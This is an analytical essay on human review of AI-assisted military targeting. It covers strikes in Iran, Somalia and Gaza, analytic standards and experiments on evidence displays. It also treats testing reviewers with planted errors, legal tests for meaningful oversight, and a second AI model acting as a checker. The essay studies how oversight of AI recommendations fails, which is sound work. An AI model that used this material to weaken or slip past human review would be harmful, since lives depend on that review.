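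Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, makes a more useful criticism. He summarises the mission's view as "the attack resulted from a reckless failure to verify the target", and thinks the mission should have said more to make a convincing case. Officers who hit the building they aimed at, sincerely believing it was military, have made a terrible mistake but have not necessarily committed a crime. That depends largely on how careless they were, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime.

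The mission interviewed 73 people and studied satellite imagery, videos, photographs, munitions and official Iranian statements. This material could not show what the American reviewers had on their screens, when the entry was last confirmed, or whether anyone had raised a doubt, but the Pentagon's own inquiry could.

That inquiry has moved slowly. CNN reported that the Pentagon put off an intelligence review connected with the attack, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. But a source told CNN that officials "knew within days" how the mistake had happened. In a July AP article archived by Airwars, an American official said the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school's site.

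The strike also drew attention to staff who might have looked for such mistakes. In 2022 the Pentagon formalised a programme of about 200 people to reduce civilian harm. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that Central Command's team then shrank from ten people to one, and that the command restored only a handful of positions during the operations in Iran. Bryant, a former specialist in the programme, told ProPublica that it now existed mostly on paper, though he is not a neutral witness because the Pentagon had forced him out. Nobody can show that the missing staff, whose main job was to look for civilians, would have reviewed this building before the strike.

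In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio reported. The Minab strike supports that warning. It gives less support to the idea that removing the software would have solved the problem, because a printed list with the same entry could have led to the same strike.

### Somalia: civilian deaths before and after Maven

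The United States has been fighting al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group in Somalia, for nearly two decades. Maven's computer vision arrived at an airbase there in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, November 2026) used that date to divide the records of Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, into the periods before and after it. The Intercept co-published the analysis.

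Airwars compiles its records from military statements, local and international news, photographs, videos, social media and documents obtained under freedom of information law. Shabibi compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the totals, from which the deaths per strike follow:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
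|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, but much of the rise came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 correspond to the increase in strikes and about 19 to the increase in deaths per strike.

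Chance could account for the change in the last row. If the row means roughly 9 strikes out of 64 and 32 out of 153, the share rose by about 7 percentage points. If the strikes are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 18. The figures are compatible with strikes becoming considerably more dangerous for civilians or slightly less dangerous.

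The rise in strikes is too large to dismiss as chance, and Maven may have contributed to it, since the programme aimed to find more targets and speed up attacks. But The Intercept (2020) reported that the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017. Until then, strikes there had followed the "near certainty" standard. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

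The looser rules applied for only roughly the last nine months of the "before" period but for all of the "after" period, so one would expect more strikes in the second period even without Maven. Splitting the first period at March 2017 would help to separate the effect of the rules from any effect of Maven. A stronger study would compare Somalia with another country where the rules loosened at the same time but Maven was not in use.

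The quality of the records may have changed too. Another organisation gathered the data for the years before 2019, and a more thorough monitor will find more deaths even if the actual number stays the same. The count also depends on which reports are included. Airwars' archived data page, *US Forces in Somalia*, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths over almost 19 years, counting only reports that Airwars judged "fair" or that the United States had confirmed. The minimums in the new analysis add up to 104 in just four years, so either the analysis includes reports that the page leaves out or Airwars has revised its records.

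It would be most informative to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not. The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used it, and the joint article acknowledges that establishing AI's role in a large enough sample is "nigh impossible". The article also says there is no evidence for the claim that Maven made strikes more accurate or less harmful. That is a fair reply to people who make the claim, but these data also cannot show that Maven made strikes worse.

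Manson reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain under uncertain conditions, and sometimes with less than 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, since developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from that country. Palantir told the journalists that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but its statement included no figures for Somalia.

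Official figures cannot supply the missing information. The archived Airwars page shows that the United States has confirmed only five civilian deaths. In 2018 US Africa Command tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties and judged two to be credible, according to a document that The Intercept (2019) obtained. The document and remarks by a former commander suggested that the command might be counting every military-age man it killed as a combatant. If it was, its records would hide cases where a civilian man was mistaken for a combatant, which is the kind of mistake a targeting system is most likely to make.

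Checking has since become harder. The command has announced at least 104 strikes in 2026, but it stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025 (DeCamp, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, 2026).

### What each reviewer could have known

The reviewers at Minab had the best opportunity to find the mistake, because the target was a fixed building that had looked like a school for years. A recent satellite picture or an internet search would have been enough to raise a doubt, without an informant or other secret source. The officers who approved the strike may have been too busy to check, but the agencies maintaining the entry had had about a decade to do so.

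It is less clear whether a reviewer in Gaza could have found the mistakes. A reviewer cannot tell from a voice alone whether the speaker is the fighter who first used the phone number or the brother who has it now. Other records might have helped, such as earlier recordings, the ages of people in the household or the date on which the phone's contacts suddenly changed. According to the officers, the army held raw intelligence on the people Lavender marked but did not require anyone to examine it. With more time and different orders, the reviewer could probably have found some of the mistakes, but even a careful search would have missed others.

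An American strike in Somalia on 1 April 2018 shows how little live video may reveal. It killed a woman named Luul and her daughter Mariam, who were travelling in a truck. A relative driving the other way recognised them in the passenger seat. The Americans watching the video could not see them as clearly, and they knew they were unsure who was inside. They disagreed about how many people were in the truck. The Intercept, which published the Pentagon's investigation, reports that the attack followed months of "target development". Investigators acknowledged that a woman and child had died but concluded that the operators had followed standard procedures. Nobody has reported that Maven played a part in this attack.

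Shabibi describes an attack in Syria in which the software's role is better known. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Manson reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed two men and badly wounded a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home from work at an olive press.

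Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but an explanation of that detection could at most have shown which parts of the image resembled a vehicle, not whether the men in it were a threat. The commander had very little time and was protecting troops during a raid, so he had far less chance of learning who the men were than reviewers of a planned target would have had. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and has never released the results of a second review.

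## What a review able to catch errors would involve

Suppose the officer reviewing the man in the fictional case has two hours, access to the original records and the authority to refuse. The system gives her a name, two links and a score of 0.95. She has to check that the person in the records belongs to the armed group and that the man at the address is that person.

Intelligence agencies already have rules for much of this work. The main American document is *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. According to the National Intelligence University, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the estimate of Iraq's weapons prompted Congress to demand checks on the quality of analysis. *IC Analytic Standards* records that the director approved the standards again in 2023. They cover written analysis rather than the approval of strikes, but most would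 help the officer with this file.

### Working through the man's file

She starts with the phone, because a single date could disprove link B. The phone company can tell her when the fighter's account closed and when the man's opened. If it can't, the call records might help. When a number passes to a stranger, the old contacts usually stop calling and new ones appear, whereas if a fighter gives his phone to a comrade, some contacts they share will probably remain. In this file, the number was inactive for two years and came back into use 18 months ago with entirely different contacts.

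A record often needs more than one date, because an event happens on one day, a clerk enters it in a database on another, and an analyst may confirm it later or never. Link B could carry last month's date only because someone copied an old list into a new system. ODNI tells analysts to describe the "age and continued currency of information", along with a source's possible motives and the chance that an enemy planted the information.

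Next she traces both links back to the original reports. The number joined the group a year ago, when the man already had it, so link A is about him. If it had joined when it was still the fighter's, both links would rest on a single fact.

She then lists the innocent reasons he might have for being in the group and works out what each would look like in the records. If the group is for his street, most members' phones should be there at night, and the messages should be about water and power cuts. If the group plans attacks, its members may live far apart, and the messages should cluster around the dates of ambushes. She reads the messages and finds they are about the water supply. Two of the 60 members are known fighters, roughly the same share as in the population.

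| What the officer knows | Chance that he is a member |
|---|---|
| He has both links, and nobody has checked them | 76% |
| The phone company reissued the number, so link B counts for nothing | 24% |
| The group is for his street, so link A adds almost nothing | about 3% |

The last figure is rough, because the street may have fighters nobody knows about.

ODNI also expects analysts to acknowledge significant contrary information. The model may have had no input that could lower the man's score, so the officer has to look for contrary evidence herself. His phone is at a bakery five nights a week and was there during two recent ambushes. He could have left it there on purpose, so she wants evidence that does not come from the phone, such as the bakery's wage list or someone who has seen him at work. A drone that follows the phone would not help much, and neither would an informant who heard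 about the man from the same intelligence office.

The answers to the same questions could have strengthened the case. If the number had never been out of use, its old contacts were still calling, and the messages told the man by name where to deliver ammunition, the officer would have evidence of what the man does and would hardly need the system's score.

In a war, the reviewer will often get no answer, because the phone company's office may be in ruins or the messages may be encrypted. She should then write "unknown" and say which conclusions depend on the missing fact, so that the commander can see how much doubt remains and apply the presumption of civilian status.

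Even a well-founded approval goes out of date. If the strike comes three weeks later, somebody has to check whether the target has left the group, confirm that he is the person at the address, and find out who else is there.

### Telling the commander how sure she is

The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) requires analysts to separate information from assumptions and to explain what follows if an important assumption is wrong. The recommendation rests on the assumption that the phone number is still linked to the fighter. A commander who reads "if the number was reissued, the probability falls from 76% to 24%" knows to ask whether it was reissued.

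The standards also attach words to probabilities. "Likely" means 55–80%, "very likely" means 80–95% and "almost certain" means 95–99%. The system's score therefore falls on the border between "very likely" and "almost certain", while the two unchecked links make the man's membership only "likely". By the end of the review, there is "almost no chance" (1–5%) that he is a member.

Analysts must keep likelihood separate from confidence, which reflects the quality of the evidence and reasoning. A confidence level would distinguish a 76% chance based on two unchecked links from one based on weeks of investigation. But the National Intelligence University reports that the directive never defined levels of confidence, and agencies have used them inconsistently. Instead of a confidence level, an armed force could have the officer list which questions she answered, which she could not answer, and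 which she did not have time to ask.

### Showing evidence for and against before any verdict

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) objects to the usual design, in which software recommends an answer and then justifies it. He compares such software to a friend called Bluster, who always tells you what to decide and defends that decision. Another friend, Prudence, asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller wants software to be more like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI, or hypothesis-driven support.

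Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that gives each piece of evidence x a weight for each hypothesis h:

weight = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

The weight of a piece of evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. With logarithms to base 10, a link that is ten times as common among members as among non-members has a weight of +1.

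The man's night work can go into the same sum. In the earlier example, 400 of the 7,500 members with both links worked regular nights, as did 1,600 of the 2,425 others. Night work is therefore about a twelfth as common among the members, which gives it a weight of −1.1. Before the officer has checked anything, her screen could show this:

| Evidence | Weight for "member" |
|---|---|
| Base rate of 3% | −1.5 |
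| Link A: messaging group | +1.0 |
| Link B: phone number | +1.0 |
| Works regular nights | −1.1 |
| Total | −0.6, or about 20% |

This display is more useful than a chart that divides 0.95 between the links, because it includes a reason to doubt the recommendation. But it requires a record of his working hours. The model Le and colleagues used also assumes that pieces of evidence are independent, so if both links came from the same fact, it would count that fact twice. They suggest letting the user adjust each weight for importance. The officer could set link B's weight to zero once she learned that the phone company had reissued the number.

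To test the idea, Le and colleagues asked 302 members of the public to judge whether 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The researchers chose houses so that the model was wrong about half of them. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence for and against it. Another saw the same evidence without being told which answer it concerned. A third saw the evidence for all three prices but no recommendation.

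| | Recommendation | Evidence for one hidden answer | Evidence for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Average time for the task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The third group followed far fewer wrong answers than the first and rejected somewhat more right ones, in about the same time. If these rates applied to 1,000 recommendations of which 100 were wrong, people would follow 53 wrong ones instead of 74, but reject 220 correct ones instead of 160. If killing a non-member is nine times as bad as leaving a member alone, as in the earlier example, following 21 fewer wrong recommendations would far outweigh rejecting 60 more correct ones. It is unknown whether soldiers reviewing files would show similar rates.

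The approach did not protect participants from error when the evidence was misleading. For one expensive house, all the evidence supported a medium price and some of it counted strongly against a high one. Every participant who saw the evidence for all three prices chose medium. Records that merge a civilian with a fighter would have much the same effect, because every item shown, for or against, could be about the wrong man.

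*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) later found less benefit. In its experiment, 290 people saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a certain theme was present. The AI was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among people who received recommendations, those who explored the evidence without a recommendation, and those who had no help. Those who explored the evidence averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who got a bare recommendation.

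What did change was how much evidence people required before saying yes. Benk and Miller measured this as

c = −½ [ Z(H) + Z(F) ]

where H is the share of real themes people found, F is the share of absent themes they wrongly reported, and Z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. A lower c means that a person says yes on less evidence. Recommendations lowered it by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations by 0.34. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation made no significant difference. People with more relevant knowledge were better at recognising themes, but they did not set a stricter threshold.

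Even shifts of this size matter when a yes means an attack. Suppose a reviewer has a c of 1.16, the baseline in the experiment, and is fairly good at telling members from non-members (Z(H) − Z(F) = 2). She approves 44% of the members and 1.5% of the non-members. If c falls by 0.34, she approves 57% of the members and 3.4% of the non-members, more than twice as many non-members as before.

One group received a recommendation and could then explore other interpretations. Its threshold also fell, by 0.21, which suggests that adding contrary evidence to a screen that already shows a recommendation may not be enough. The officer should at least record her own judgement before she sees the score. She would still know that the system had picked the man, because she has been given his file. An armed force could hide that too by mixing in files the system had not recommended, though this would give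 its reviewers more work.

People may also resist the change. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a case study in medicine, notes that weighing evidence takes more mental effort and that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation.

### How many mistakes a review removes

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. Assume that a quick reviewer rejects 30% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones, while a careful reviewer, being more demanding, rejects 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones.

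| | Quick review | Careful review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 30 | 80 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 45 | 90 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 70 | 20 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 7.6% | 2.4% |
| Time for each file | 20 seconds | 2 hours |
| Total time | under 6 hours | 2,000 hours |

The quick review lowers the share of wrong recommendations only from 10% to 7.6%. The general formula is

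share of approvals that are wrong = w(1 − d) / [ w(1 − d) + r(1 − f) ]

where w and r are the numbers of wrong and right recommendations, d is the share of wrong ones the reviewer rejects, and f is the share of right ones she rejects.

Her total number of refusals is a poor measure of how good she is. The quick reviewer refuses 75 recommendations. Someone who refused 75 at random would reject about seven or eight of the wrong ones, and 10% of the approvals would still be wrong. To know how well its reviewers work, a force has to measure d and f separately.

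The careful review takes 1,994 more hours and prevents 50 more wrong approvals, or about 40 hours of work for each. That is one person's working week, a modest amount of time to spend keeping a civilian off a target list. But the careful reviewer also rejects 45 more actual members, some of whom may go on to kill people.

Commanders can also object that good analysis is worthless if it arrives too late. The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, makes that point about intelligence reports in general, and ODNI lists timeliness among its standards. Miller proposes his method for infrequent decisions that leave time to explore the options. Nobody could spend two hours reviewing someone who is already setting up a mortar, but soldiers can see what he is doing and do not need to infer it from his phone contacts. The man in the fictional case was at home, and his links had been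 in a database for months.

For planned attacks, the force can decide how many recommendations to produce. Ten reviewers working six hours each on files can complete 30 two-hour reviews a day. If the system recommends 300 people a day, the commander can hire more reviewers, raise the threshold or accept a backlog. Cutting each review to 12 minutes would also clear the list, but the force would then have to measure the error rate again. Software could save time more safely by fetching the dates and original reports for every link before the reviewer opens the file.

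### Testing reviewers with cases whose answer is known

The simplest way to measure d is to plant wrong recommendations among the real ones and count how many the reviewers reject. *Human review*, a guide from the British data protection regulator (ICO) for organisations that use AI, lists a similar method, "mystery shopping", as an option. Testers supply deliberately misleading information to make sure that a reviewer's input is meaningful.

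For targeting, testers could take the real file of someone they know to be a civilian and add a fighter's old phone number, or merge it with another man's file as analysts once did in Afghanistan. They could also plant cases of confirmed fighters, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected every case would get a perfect result. The test system must remove each planted case as soon as the reviewer has decided, so that none can reach the people who carry out attacks.

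Small tests give imprecise estimates of how often reviewers catch errors. If reviewers reject 15 of 50 planted errors, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 19% to 44%. If they reject 60 of 200, it runs from about 24% to 37%.

Planted errors can also be easier to catch than real ones, because testers can only plant mistakes they have thought of and reviewers may learn to recognize them. If one file in three contains a planted error, reviewers will expect mistakes and look harder than usual, so the share should stay low and the test should run for months. The test must also take place under normal working conditions. A detection rate measured in a quiet training room with an hour per file is weak evidence of how many errors reviewers would catch in a unit that allows 20 seconds.

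An armed force should therefore also investigate some real cases. After a strike, a team that had no part in approving it could establish who died and whether the person approved as a target was a fighter. The team should also check a random sample of the recommendations that reviewers refused, to estimate how many fighters they are clearing, and tell the reviewers what it finds.

### The power to refuse

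A skilled reviewer can't stop a wrong strike if she will lose her job for refusing to approve it. Civilian regulators have thought for years about reviewers who lack the power to refuse, because European data protection law gives people extra rights when a machine alone makes an important decision about them. Companies that want to avoid the duties these rights create have a reason to add a human reviewer who does nothing.

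*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish regulator AEPD, quotes European Union guidelines that bar an organisation from escaping the rules on automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement". Under those guidelines, a decision is still automated if someone routinely applies the machine's profile with no actual influence on the result.

A British draft makes the test more specific. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, a person's involvement is meaningful if the person:

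- reviews the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome,
- has the ability to influence the outcome,
- has the discretion and authority to change it,
- has suitable training and understands the system's logic, limits and risks, and
- considers the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The human reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision, because spot checks would leave some people with no review at all. Designing the system does not count as review, since the designer finishes long before anyone decides about a particular person.

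The ICO wrote these criteria for organisations such as employers and lenders, and its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) notes that law enforcement and intelligence services come under separate rules. The criteria still work surprisingly well as a test for a targeting review. The 20-second check in Gaza that an officer described took place before the strike, and he may have had the formal power to refuse. But the check fails the last criterion because, by his account, the only data behind the recommendation that he looked at was what showed him whether the target was a man.

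The ICO's test is too weak because a reviewer can pass it by checking only the system's own data. In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement, an automatic clocking-in system flags an employee for lateness, and a manager reviews the system's data before issuing a warning. But if the clock is wrong, the manager may read the same wrong times and accept them. An officer who only rereads the records that produced the score has the same problem, so a targeting review also needs information from outside the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) calls for more formal, robust and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high.

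Formal authority may not be enough. The supervisor's earlier report, EDPS (2025), warns that including a human is unlikely by itself to prevent a system's harmful outcomes. It lists several common but mistaken assumptions, including that operators have the authority to decide and that explainable AI improves oversight. Fox Rothschild (2025), a law firm, summarises one of the report's conditions as the ability to act independently "without fear of repercussions".

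Because obedience is a duty in an army, reviewers would need protection to be able to refuse a strike. Someone outside the strike unit's chain of command could write their performance reports. A commander who disagrees with a refusal could appeal to a more senior reviewer, but not send the file to another reviewer who is more likely to approve it. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence has an ombuds office that intelligence analysts can approach in confidence, "without fear of reprisal", when they think someone has distorted an assessment. A similar office could help target reviewers, although they would need an answer before the attack.

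Paperwork can discourage refusals as well. ICO recommends a log of every case in which a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reasons. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a page of explanation, a tired officer has a reason to approve. It would be better to require specific reasons for both. An investigator can check a reason such as "The phone company confirmed on 3 May that the number has had the same user since 2021", whereas "Consistent with intelligence" could appear on every file.

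The log should also record which documents the officer opened, how long she spent on them, and which version of the data she saw. Every database entry should have a history showing its source, who last confirmed it and when. This might have exposed the old entry at Minab. According to DLA Piper, another law firm, the EDPS checklist also covers whether an organisation analyses the root causes of failures and whether operators can suspend the system. An officer who finds three reissued numbers in one morning should be able to halt every recommendation that depends on old numbers, instead of refusing them one at a time.

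### When the source is secret

Sometimes the officer can't see the original report because it comes from an informant or a tapped phone that she isn't cleared to know about. This is a serious reason to restrict access, since wider access could get an informant killed.

A reviewer can still learn a good deal without knowing the source's identity. ODNI expects reports to describe a source's access, reliability, possible bias and motives, and how old the information is. Somebody with full access could also tell her whether two reports come from the same informant. This would often expose double counting, though she would have to trust what she was told.

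The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on a milder version of this conflict. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes the court's February 2025 ruling on companies that refuse to explain an automated decision because the explanation would reveal a trade secret. The court held that a company can't settle the matter itself and must submit its claim to the competent authority or a court.

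The military equivalent would be a reviewer outside the unit who has clearance to see everything and can refuse the strike. Referral to this reviewer would have to be automatic because the man with the two links, unlike a rejected loan applicant, does not know that anyone is considering him and so cannot complain. If nobody with the power to refuse is allowed to see the evidence, the commander should treat it as unchecked. Protecting both the source and civilians in this way would let some real fighters escape.

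### Using another AI as the checker

A second AI could read all 1,000 files in minutes without getting tired. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar, in which several models, built from different sources and with different styles of reasoning, argue for and against competing hypotheses. It is a position paper that sets out a research agenda and does not report an experiment.

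How much a second model helps depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it catches 80% of errors in the first model's reasoning but none in the records both models use. If all 100 wrong recommendations come from bad reasoning, it misses 20. If half come from false records, such as a phone number attributed to the wrong man, it misses all 50 of those and 10 of the reasoning errors, for a total of 60. Using a different developer or a different kind of model would not help catch the 50 record errors, although access to different records might.

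The second model is probably most useful for finding things a person can verify. It could search for conflicting dates, list every report that traces back to the same phone, or look for the strongest evidence that the man is a civilian. If it gives a second verdict instead, the officer may treat agreement between the two machines as confirmation and check less herself. The force can test the second model's effect by planting errors in files and comparing how many of them reviewers catch with and without it.

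### Whether a reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, doubts that better review is the right goal. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms, although the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. Promising that a person will check every decision also makes a flawed algorithm seem safe to adopt, and lets the agency and the vendor blame that person when the algorithm causes harm. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Ben Green as saying that the overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

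The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) similarly warns that focusing on the review can distract from whether an organisation should use the algorithm at all.

The obvious reply is that even a poor reviewer does some good. In the example above, the quick review stops 30 wrong recommendations, and getting rid of it would put those 30 people back on the list. This is right if the armed force would use the system anyway. But suppose the government would have rejected a system that is wrong 10% of the time, and agreed to it only because an officer would check each name. The review has then helped to put 70 wrongly recommended people on the approved list who would not otherwise have been there. (Whatever method the force would have used instead makes mistakes too, so the net effect could be smaller.)

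Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review both through democratic procedures.

An armed force could meet the second demand by testing its reviewers with planted errors. Suppose the government decides that no more than 2% of approved targets may be wrong, 10% of the system's recommendations are wrong, and reviewers reject 5% of the correct ones. By the formula above, reviewers must reject at least 83% of the wrong ones. If they catch only 30% in a realistic test, the force can't cite their review as a reason to use the system.

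Public approval is harder to arrange for a secret weapon programme than for a benefits office. A parliamentary committee could examine the test in private, but it would need its own experts to judge whether the planted errors were realistic. The force could publish at least the detection rate, the time allowed for each file and the number of refusals, because an enemy could not use those figures to work out which phone habits to avoid.
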